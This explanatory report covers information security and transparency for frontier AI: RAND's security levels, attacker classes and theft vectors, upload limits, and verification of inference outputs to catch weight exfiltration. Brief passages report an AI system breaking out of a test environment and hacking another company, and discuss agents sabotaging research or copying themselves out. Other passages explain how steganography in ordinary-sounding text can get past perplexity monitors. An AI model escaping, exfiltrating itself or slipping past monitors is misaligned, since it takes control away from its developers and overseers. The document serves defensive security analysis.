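# Information security and public transparency as controls on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

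## How security and publication are meant to lower the risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Its developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and governments rely on two measures to reduce this risk. Information security protects the trained model from theft. Public transparency means that the developer publishes what the model can do, how it tested the model and which safeguards it applies. Safeguards are measures to prevent the model from being misused or causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning abusive accounts.

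The definition of frontier AI is partly a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. In its report on protecting AI models, the American research organisation RAND (2024) defined frontier models more narrowly, as those that match or exceed the most advanced of their day.

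### What a thief gets

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples, until the outputs are good. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

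Training produces a file of the model's weights, which RAND put in the terabytes in 2024. Anyone who copies it gets the result of the training without paying for it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at under five dollars per million tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 750,000 words. The reported training cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was $78 million. Both figures are old, but they give a fair idea of the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one.

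Concentrating on the weights is also practical, because they are easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often come from public websites. The weights are too big to memorise, and hardly anyone at the company needs to read the whole file.

Theft also removes a model's safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy of the weights. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but whoever holds them can undo it with a little more training. Bengio and colleagues cite many studies in which people removed the safeguards of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they expect stolen weights to pose similar risks. A stolen model would probably be more capable than an open-weight one, since they estimate that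 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by up to about a year in late 2025. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it is out.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. So weights can get out, but it is harder to say whether thieves have taken any from a well-guarded company. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that they have not, because a competent spy would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

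### Two paths to a catastrophe

On the theft path, someone copies the weights, strips the safeguards and uses the model to do great harm. On the other path, the harm comes from use of the model by its developer or by customers who buy access.

In an essay on why testing a model just before public release is insufficient, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, distinguished the theft of a model from harms that don't require theft. A company's staff could misuse a powerful model in secret. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, could pursue a goal nobody intended and sabotage the company's research. Customers could misuse the public product. Harm without theft occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models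 going rogue*).

Much of the second path involves internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Some researchers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that a developer uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, even if the public can buy access to the same model. This definition seems more useful for thinking about risk, because a model that writes the training code for its successor could do damage whether or not it is also on sale.

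A company can stop the harm from a model's public or internal use by ending that use. But as METR points out, the model's weights are still on the company's computers and still worth stealing. Training a dangerous model therefore creates a risk of theft even if the company never uses it.

Security reduces the risk from theft by lowering the chance that an attacker gets the weights in a given year, or by making the attacker take longer. RAND grades security by the strength of attacker it can resist, from amateurs to the most capable states. Even a delay helps, because the filters and bans still apply while the only copies are on the developer's servers, and a model that was far ahead of others when it was new may be unremarkable by the time a thief gets it.

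Developers say in advance how much security they will apply in a safety framework, a published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards and level of security. Stronger measures are usually tied to a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve frameworks, of which eleven dealt with the security of weights and nine had capability thresholds. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards before it deploys the model and suitable security while it develops it. The next threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so it also covers the second path.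 Companies have since revised some of these policies.

Publication lowers the risk only indirectly, because a report on a model's dangers does not itself stop an attacker or restrain an agent. Someone with the power to change something has to read and understand it. That person might be a regulator who can order a fix, a customer who can refuse to buy, or a board member who learns something from the report that managers had not mentioned.

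Charnock and colleagues describe several ways publication could lower the risk. Governments and outside experts can track how capable the models are and how much supervision they get, and write better rules as a result. Companies may behave better because they expect scrutiny or because a competitor has published something more impressive. People can also compare a company's published claims with what it does later. The paper supports these ideas mostly with argument rather than evidence. For the effect of expected scrutiny, it cites a study in which employees tended to work better when they anticipated an audit, a situation quite different from AI companies publishing safety reports.

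People can sometimes act on published information without the developer changing anything. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. If the company keeps this ability quiet, people will be easier to fool because they won't know to be suspicious of pictures.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how the two paths combine. Every number here is made up, and none is an estimate of the real risk.

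Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model's weights in a given year, and that a theft leads to catastrophe 20% of the time. Theft then contributes a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the developer's own use or sale of the model contributes another 3%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95.1%, which leaves a total risk of about 4.9%.

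If the company improves its security and the chance of theft falls to 2%, the risk of a catastrophe through theft falls to 0.4% and the total risk to about 3.4%.

| Invented case | Through theft | Through own use or sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft 10% likely | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Theft 2% likely | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Theft impossible | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Theft 2% likely, other path halved | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

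The first round of security work removes almost a third of the total risk. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the company's own use of its AI, so even perfect security would only bring the total down to 3%. After that first round, this company would gain more from halving the risk of its own use than from preventing all remaining theft.

The same calculation can include publication. Suppose the developer publishes a worrying test result, and acting on it would halve the 3% risk. There is an 80% chance that a suitable person reads it, a 50% chance that this reader understands it, and a 25% chance that a reader who understands it has the power to force a change and uses it. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance that someone acts on the result, so on average publishing it lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points. If a new law raised the 25% chance to 75%, publishing the same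 result would lower the risk by three times as much.

The independence assumption matters little with probabilities this small, because the total in the first case must be between 3% and 5% however the two paths are related. The 20% is less certain. It depends on what the model can do and who steals it, and better security changes who steals it by stopping weak attackers before strong ones. The few who still succeed may be more dangerous than the average thief was before, or perhaps more careful if they are governments with something to lose. A fivefold cut in thefts would therefore not necessarily cut the risk from theft fivefold.

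### Secrecy and openness

A company that follows both policies has to keep secrets and publish at the same time, and these aims can conflict. METR, which argues for more disclosure, concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and that keeping quiet about a model's existence or abilities gives it some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of.

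Still, secrecy and openness conflict less than they seem to, because the secret to protect is mostly the model's weights, a file of numbers that the public doesn't need. To judge whether a company is careful, regulators and journalists need to know what the model can do, how the company tested it, what policy governs its use and what has gone wrong so far. A thief who learns all this is hardly any closer to having the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends more openness about such matters, including safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after it.

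Security depends on some openness, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company guards its weights well. RAND argues that policymakers and companies need a shared understanding of how much protection particular measures actually provide. Without it, the public has to rely on the private judgement of one company's security team, whose mistakes could hurt many people outside the company.

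The two aims conflict over some kinds of information. Exact descriptions of a company's defences would help an intruder, and details of how a model could assist with a weapon would help someone who wanted to build one. Other information is commercially sensitive. For example, competitors can learn about a company's plans from how it divides its computing power between research and customers, and Charnock and colleagues worry that this could push them to speed up. Companies can partly resolve the conflict by publishing a summary or by publishing later. METR compares this with how security researchers handle a newly found software flaw, which they can disclose responsibly without announcing it immediately.

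Outsiders who see only a summary have to trust whoever wrote it, so the usual proposal is to let independent reviewers see the confidential material. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want something like financial auditing, in which outside experts examine the private records and publish a conclusion. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the proposal, but some evidence supports it. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around non-public versions of safety filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies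 used the findings to strengthen the filters. Charnock and colleagues cite both cases as benefits of transparency in general, but the testers found these flaws through confidential access, and publishing a report would not have exposed them.

How much such a review can establish depends on what the reviewers can see, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Bommasani and colleagues, who describe their approach as "trust but verify", would pair publication with outside evaluation and legal protection for whistleblowers, since employees may know about problems that the company has neither published nor shown to a reviewer.

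## Security levels for model weights

Outside reviewers and regulators need a standard for judging a company's current security and the commitments in its safety framework to protect its next model. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last, and lists the measures a company would need to reach them.

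### How RAND built the scale

The scale is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other jobs. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by a company's own people. The scale also draws on academic papers, security firms' reports, government guidance and press accounts of past break-ins.

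With the experts' help, they divided attackers into five classes and listed ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found a case in which somebody had used it successfully against a real computer system. They also included a few methods that several experts knew from undisclosed cases, and some new ones specific to AI that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work.

The experts then scored each method's feasibility for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw draft scores, objected to any they thought wrong and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave remarks or ranges instead of a single number. RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

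These scores largely determined which level each defence went into. A defence against a given method belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method. If the experts thought that only the two strongest classes of attacker could tap a building's cables, for example, a company would need protection against tapping at SL4 but not at SL3. The authors adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because some defences depend on others and a company needs a backup in case one fails.

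### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations, so the same hacker or government can appear in more than one class. An experienced hacker who uses the same crude attack on everybody counts as OC1, along with hobbyists, but counts as OC2 if he puts moderate effort into the attack. OC4 covers the standard work of leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

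*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top class as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These people have expertise years ahead of anything public, and can use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades.

OC3 contains famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because defending against any of them costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled engineer already has a badge and a login, which a criminal gang would have to obtain, but the gang may be much better at finding software flaws. RAND scored each attack method by the most capable attacker in the class, so the OC3 scores together reflect a combination of abilities that probably no single OC3 attacker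 has.

### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that would help a thief get the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories, which include 15 of the vectors, are ordinary computer intrusion. The attacker runs his own code on the company's machines, takes over a real account, breaks the access control system, or bypasses it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights or a badly configured server. These attacks often begin on unimportant systems. The intruders who breached LastPass, a password manager, started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

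Five methods are specific to AI. They include exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, reconstructing a model's weights from its answers, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). Most of the experts agreed that nobody really knew how well such attacks would work.

The other 18 methods fall outside the usual concerns of a company's IT department. An attacker can eavesdrop on equipment or pick up the signals it gives off, get into the building, tamper with something the company buys, or recruit someone who works there. The most extreme methods include armed break-in and military takeover. RAND points out that a foreign agent can pose as someone else, so an employee who would never help a foreign government might do so unknowingly.

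The experts largely agreed about ordinary intrusion but disagreed a good deal about physical entry, suppliers, eavesdropping and spies. They mostly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. RAND also found eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight.

RAND thinks it may well have underestimated state attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. States also reuse their tools, so an estimate that a software flaw costs $500,000 to find is a poor guide to what it costs an agency that found it years ago for another purpose.

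### The five levels

Each level in the table includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and crude mass attacks (OC1) | Encryption of the weights; access only for relevant staff; access logs; standard commercial security products; a guarded data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; monitoring of all copies; physical security keys for logging in; outside penetration tests |
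| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | A few central stores; hardened interfaces that prevent copying; limits on how many people have access; two-person approval; staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies (OC4) | Physically separate storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; a ban on phones and laptops nearby; stricter vetting |
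| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network or purpose-built sealed devices; armed guards; nobody alone with the system; mathematically verified key hardware |

The first two levels consist mostly of good standard practice. At SL1, RAND advises buying well-known security products, since a small team that builds its own will probably introduce more vulnerabilities than it fixes. At SL2, the main task is to do everything properly and leave no blind spots. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

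RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the specified attacker, or most of that attacker's attempts, but says of a system at SL5 only that someone could plausibly claim this.

### What changes from SL3 to SL5

SL3 assumes that the attacker is already inside, either as an employee or through an employee's computer. RAND therefore wants nobody, however senior, to be able to read the weights directly. Staff would work with the model through an interface that doesn't give them the file. A researcher could send inputs to the model and get outputs back, or run any code on a machine that releases data only very slowly. Anyone who needs more freedom would work in an isolated room. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should have access to the restricted machine, 50 to the isolated room, and 20 to the weights for copying. Each copy would still need approval from several people, including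 a senior executive.

Much of the burden of SL3 falls on researchers. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals read the full weights, which RAND says would break SL3's rules. Staff with access would also undergo screening every six months. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of stealing data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

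At SL4 the company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because a leading intelligence agency may know about flaws that nobody else has discovered. The weights move into a protected setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre, physically separate from everything else, including the company's own offices. Every connection goes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. The hardware also enforces an egress limit on every connection, which caps how much data may leave the protected network in a given time.

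SL4 also calls for confidential computing. In an ordinary machine, the weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so anyone who controls the machine can read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which also holds the decryption key. This part runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and it releases only the model's answers. The experts supported this more strongly than most of RAND's other proposals, although in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were still immature and did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

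This level costs more than SL3 because the company has to change what it builds and buys. RAND doubts that standard cloud services could provide it. The usual machine-learning software has so many outside components that it would probably fail the review, so the company would have to secure it at great effort or write its own. The security team grows from at least two dozen people to about 100. It must include at least ten people with first-hand experience of capable state attackers, and it gets a veto over product decisions.

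SL5 makes a model much less convenient to sell. The company can either keep the weights on a completely isolated network, where any data leaving needs several people's approval, or lock them inside a device modelled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without ever revealing it. RAND expected a company to need these sealed devices for any model in regular service, but knew of no existing device that would work for AI. SL5 also involves expensive physical security, including round-the-clock armed guards and inspections of equipment for drill holes and swapped cables. If someone loses the key to the weights, the company cannot recover it.

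The number of independent layers of defence also doubles with each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND calls a layer independent if experts believe it would hold even if an attacker got through all the others. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of beating any one layer. The chance of beating them all is then 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. These figures hold only if beating one layer doesn't make the others easier to beat, and a state attacker will look for something the layers share, such as the same make of chip or the same trusted administrator.

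### A draft standard for the top level

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that some of the work might take years. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 to prepare that work. About 100 people take part in the group's technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements name the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, but being named doesn't imply endorsement.

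The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in, and Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of them for AI. One control, for example, requires two people to approve certain sensitive commands but doesn't specify which. The draft tells companies to concentrate on operations that involve the most dangerous models or the keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

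The draft has sections on ten of the catalogue's families of controls:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply chain risk management
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

It starts with the measures that take longest to put in place and deliberately leaves most of the others for later versions.

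The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, where people develop, train and run models internally. The network can span several buildings. Only machines in smaller areas of it, called weight enclaves, can access the weights. Enclaves run only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write code interactively in them. Experiments that an AI model has written for itself run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges.

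Each enclave has to fit inside one building, with a physical limit on how much data can flow out. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. According to the paper, this rule may make it infeasible for companies to train one model across several sites. The paper mentions a speculative training method in which the sites exchange updates once a day by carrying disks between them. It leaves open whether long-distance links can ever be secure enough against a state, in which case the rule could be relaxed.

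The buildings follow part of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks the signals that electronic equipment gives off. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors so that no one can slip in behind somebody else. A company can't easily add all this to a finished data centre, which is the argument for including it in the plans now. The approval process looks weak, because the company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve the building and outsiders would have to rely on the company's word.

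Chips take even longer because companies buy them from a few suppliers, and protective features have to be designed in before manufacturing. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip that can keep its memory private even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. They report that Blackwell chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier, still depended on the computer's main processor for some of this protection. The available products also did not stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. Confidential computing had therefore progressed since RAND's report, but not far enough for SL5.

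The draft sets five grades of sensitivity for staff. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and for the top two grades investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. Only staff in the top grade may enter the protected zones without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Some staff would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Hiring, vetting and training enough people willing to accept these conditions also takes a long time.

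The draft's scope is wider than RAND's. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and protects valuable research code as well as weights. Incoming data could carry hidden attacks on the models, so it would be screened first in a separate staging area, though the draft acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The draft also counts a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems, or to sabotage research, as a kind of insider. Many of the same defences would help against such a model, but this version has none designed specifically for it.

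### Judgement in place of break-in rates

Nobody has counted how often OC4 attackers defeat systems at SL4, and doing so would be difficult. For the feasibility scores, RAND asked experts to imagine an attack on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus whatever specific barrier the method was meant to overcome. The scores therefore give a reasonable idea of what an attacker can do to a poorly defended company, but they are much weaker evidence that the full set of SL4 measures would stop an attacker. RAND also attached no probability to the word "likely".

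There is also less evidence about what works at the higher security levels. Amateurs and criminals attack companies all the time, so defenders have a lot of experience of what stops them, but top-priority state operations are rare and secret. The experts broadly agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about basics at the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

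Those beliefs are very different, and the scale's middle position is a compromise between them. The most controversial measures were those that most disrupt work, including the egress limit and the limit on how many people can access the weights. Some experts insisted on cutting that number to a few dozen or fewer, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Fourteen of the 32 worked for the companies that would bear the cost, which may have influenced some answers, but security specialists also have their own reasons to recommend more security. RAND's report doesn't establish whether either bias mattered.

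The levels are also hard to use as a test, because the experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which matter most. A company that has implemented 90% of the SL4 measures might be nearly as secure as one that has implemented them all, or it might lack a critical one. RAND warns that a strong defence in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a forgotten copy of the weights could make the other defences useless. It presents its lists as guidance and says they are neither a complete standard nor a basis for certifying compliance.

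Realistic attacks by hired testers are the best available check on security. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team that has the system's source code and an employee's login. For SL4, it adds software inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself and reach the internet. If the software ever succeeds, the company has found a real hole, even if it has met every item on its checklist. But testers can't spend $1 billion, threaten an employee's family or place an agent at a chip factory, so a clean result is good evidence that the company can keep out criminals but much weaker evidence that it can keep out states.

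The scale is still useful for telling weak security from strong, and the lower three levels seem fairly solid. SL4 and SL5 are better understood as informed guesses about what those levels of security would require.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

Current practice is probably a long way off. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting properly into SL3, and that perhaps a few of the most advanced were starting on SL4. It stressed that none of this was public.

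Sceptics doubt that any system in daily use could withstand a top-priority state operation, whatever companies' security is like now. People have to repair the system, bring in new equipment and decide who may enter, and a patient attacker needs to find only one mistake. Detailed rules don't help if the mistake is in the rules. Good examples are the serious breaches, cited by RAND itself, at several US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. In 2024, RAND also believed that standard products and principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

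Proponents can accept most of this, because they don't claim that SL5 is unbreakable. By RAND's definition, an SL5 system should plausibly stop most top-priority operations, so some could still succeed. A system that only delayed a theft by a couple of years would still be worth having.

Thiergart and colleagues also propose to change what "daily use" means. RAND assumed that companies would want to serve their best models to customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues design mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect most of such a model's value to come from internal use. That model can run on a network with no outbound connections. The argument works well as long as the company keeps the model internal. Once the company wants to sell access, it faces RAND's original problem, and the sealed devices that RAND proposed as the solution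 would have to exist.

RAND has a precedent for secrets that people use constantly and rarely lose. The security of ordinary websites depends on a small number of master keys, which their owners keep in hardware security modules. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because a key is tiny and does one simple job, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes, runs across many chips at once and changes during training.

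A frontier model's size helps the defender. The sceptics' examples don't reflect this, because the documents and hacking tools that the US agencies lost were small. A frontier model is a huge file, and an egress limit can make it slow to copy out over the network. The limit can't stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk, since one that holds terabytes fits in a pocket. This is why so much of the work at SL5 concerns physical access, searches and personnel.

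The proponents' biggest concession is that a private company cannot investigate job candidates as a government would. It can check only what the law allows it to see and has no access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff grades as the best private approximation of a clearance system, but leave open whether that is good enough against the attackers they have in mind. If it isn't, companies would need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal powers, all of which depend on a government. RAND also expected SL5 to require help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the top levels for protecting know-how might need such help too.

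A government that helps protect model weights by vetting staff and inspecting buildings would also learn a great deal about how to break in. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, and it warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it at home.

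## Limiting and detecting the copying of weights

An egress limit, which caps the rate of outgoing data, hinders the theft of model weights because they are much larger than emails or source code and so take much longer to send out. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, that a company set this cap just high enough to serve its customers. A thief with complete control of the company's servers would then have to send the weights out under the same cap as the answers to customers.

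A cap is also simple, because a device on the outgoing line can count bytes without inspecting their content. Disguising the data therefore doesn't help the thief get more out. Greenblatt argues that even a cap too loose to prevent theft is an obstacle, because the thief has to take over a substantial share of the company's outgoing traffic.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* relies on the assumption that a company's normal outflow of data is roughly the same size as the weights of its best model. If customers downloaded a hundred times the size of the weights every day, any cap that let business continue would also let a thief copy the weights in about a quarter of an hour.

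### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy the weights is

T = S / (r × f × B)

where S is the size of the weights, r is the factor by which a thief can compress them, B is the outflow the cap permits, and f is the share of that outflow the thief can use unnoticed. The defender can reduce B by tightening the cap and f by watching the traffic.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 2 megabytes a second, or about 173 gigabytes a day. These numbers are illustrative but not unrealistic. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put the traffic of data centres that serve language models at "often hundreds of gigabytes per day".

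| Case | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| Every byte usable, no compression | 5.8 days |
| 0.5% usable, no compression | 3.2 years |
| 0.5% usable, compression by a factor of 10 | 116 days |

In the first case, the cap gives the security team less than a week. A thief who starts on a Friday evening would have the whole model by the following Thursday. This is still much better than no cap, because the team has time to notice the theft and stop it, but they need good alarms and people with the authority to act on them over a weekend. The case is also pessimistic because it assumes the thief uses all the capacity under the cap, which would leave none for customers' answers and lead them to complain.

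In the second case, the thief can hide data in only 0.5% of the traffic, and the model will probably be well behind the state of the art by the time the copy is complete. Rinberg and colleagues think leaks this slow may not matter to either side. The defender's main task is then to keep that percentage as low for years.

The third case shows why the second is too optimistic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress weights much further than companies normally do, so defenders should plan for the compressed size. A theft that takes 116 days still yields a model worth having, and it gives the company less than four months to find the intruder.

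Delaying a theft is useful only if someone is likely to notice it in the meantime or if the model loses its value. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, which gives a thief who needs T days a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing unnoticed. They set p at 0.1%, on the assumption that a careful thief would keep activity low. At that rate, a thief who needs 116 days has an 89% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 3.2 years has a 31% chance. If the company raises the daily chance of detection to 1%, those figures fall to 31% and almost zero. The 0.1% is a guess, and in reality the chance would rise with the thief's activity, but the calculation is a good reason to spend money on detecting intruders as well as slowing them down.

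B depends heavily on what the company sells. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who receives ten pages of text a day takes about 30 kilobytes out of the network. One who also receives a picture, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video takes about 1.2 gigabytes, nearly 40,000 times as much. A cap high enough to allow video would hardly slow a thief down. Brown and colleagues suggest producing the media on separate machines, with only a low-bandwidth connection between those machines and the servers that hold the language model's weights.

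The cap's effect also depends on where the company applies it. If the company serves a model from ten sites, each with a tenth of the total allowance, a thief who has broken into one site needs ten times as long to copy the weights. But a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, which takes no longer than copying them from a single site with the full allowance. Rinberg and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. Alarms therefore have to be based on the combined traffic from every site.

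### Checking that the answers are genuine

To reduce f, the company has to make it hard to hide data in the answers it sends out. The obvious approach is to look for strange text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes doing this by measuring perplexity, which is how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. Such a filter should catch a server that sends out long strings of numbers. Rinberg and colleagues, who include Karvonen, accept that a capable attacker can get past it with steganography, in this case by hiding the data in natural-sounding prose.

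Their alternative is to check whether the model would have written the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The computer derives its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should draw the same tokens. A server that hides data in an answer has to send some tokens the model would not have drawn.

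The system has three stages:

1. A gateway between the servers and the internet logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

Recomputing an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the verification server already has the full text and can calculate the probabilities at every position in a single pass rather than one token at a time. Throughput is typically three to ten times higher than in generation.

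The sample can also be small. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A 99% chance of including at least 100 requires a sample of 12,460 messages.

However, even uncompromised servers do not reproduce answers perfectly. Chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary with how busy the server is. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a small open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

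The verification server therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, and a thief can hide data by choosing among these tokens. If the server would accept only one token at some position, the thief can't hide anything there. With two acceptable tokens the thief can hide one bit, and with eight, three bits. Adding up these amounts over an answer gives an upper limit on how much data any scheme could hide in it without failing the check.

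The experiments covered four open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the Qwen3 model, the ceiling was below 0.5% of the information sent, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. A freely chosen token can carry about 16 bits, so 0.5% is roughly 0.08 bits per token.

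The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. In a test of 250,000 honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 2,500 wrongly flagged tokens and the second about 25. At either rate, a company could not investigate every flag on a busy service. It would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method of combining flags to each company.

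The paper also derives a tighter limit for cases where the thief's outside accomplice doesn't know the seed. In its experiments, only about 2% of tokens left any real choice. If each of those is a choice between two tokens, the thief gets about one bit for every fifty tokens sent. The tighter limit requires the company to generate its random numbers in a more restrictive way, and the paper describes the calculation as very simplified.

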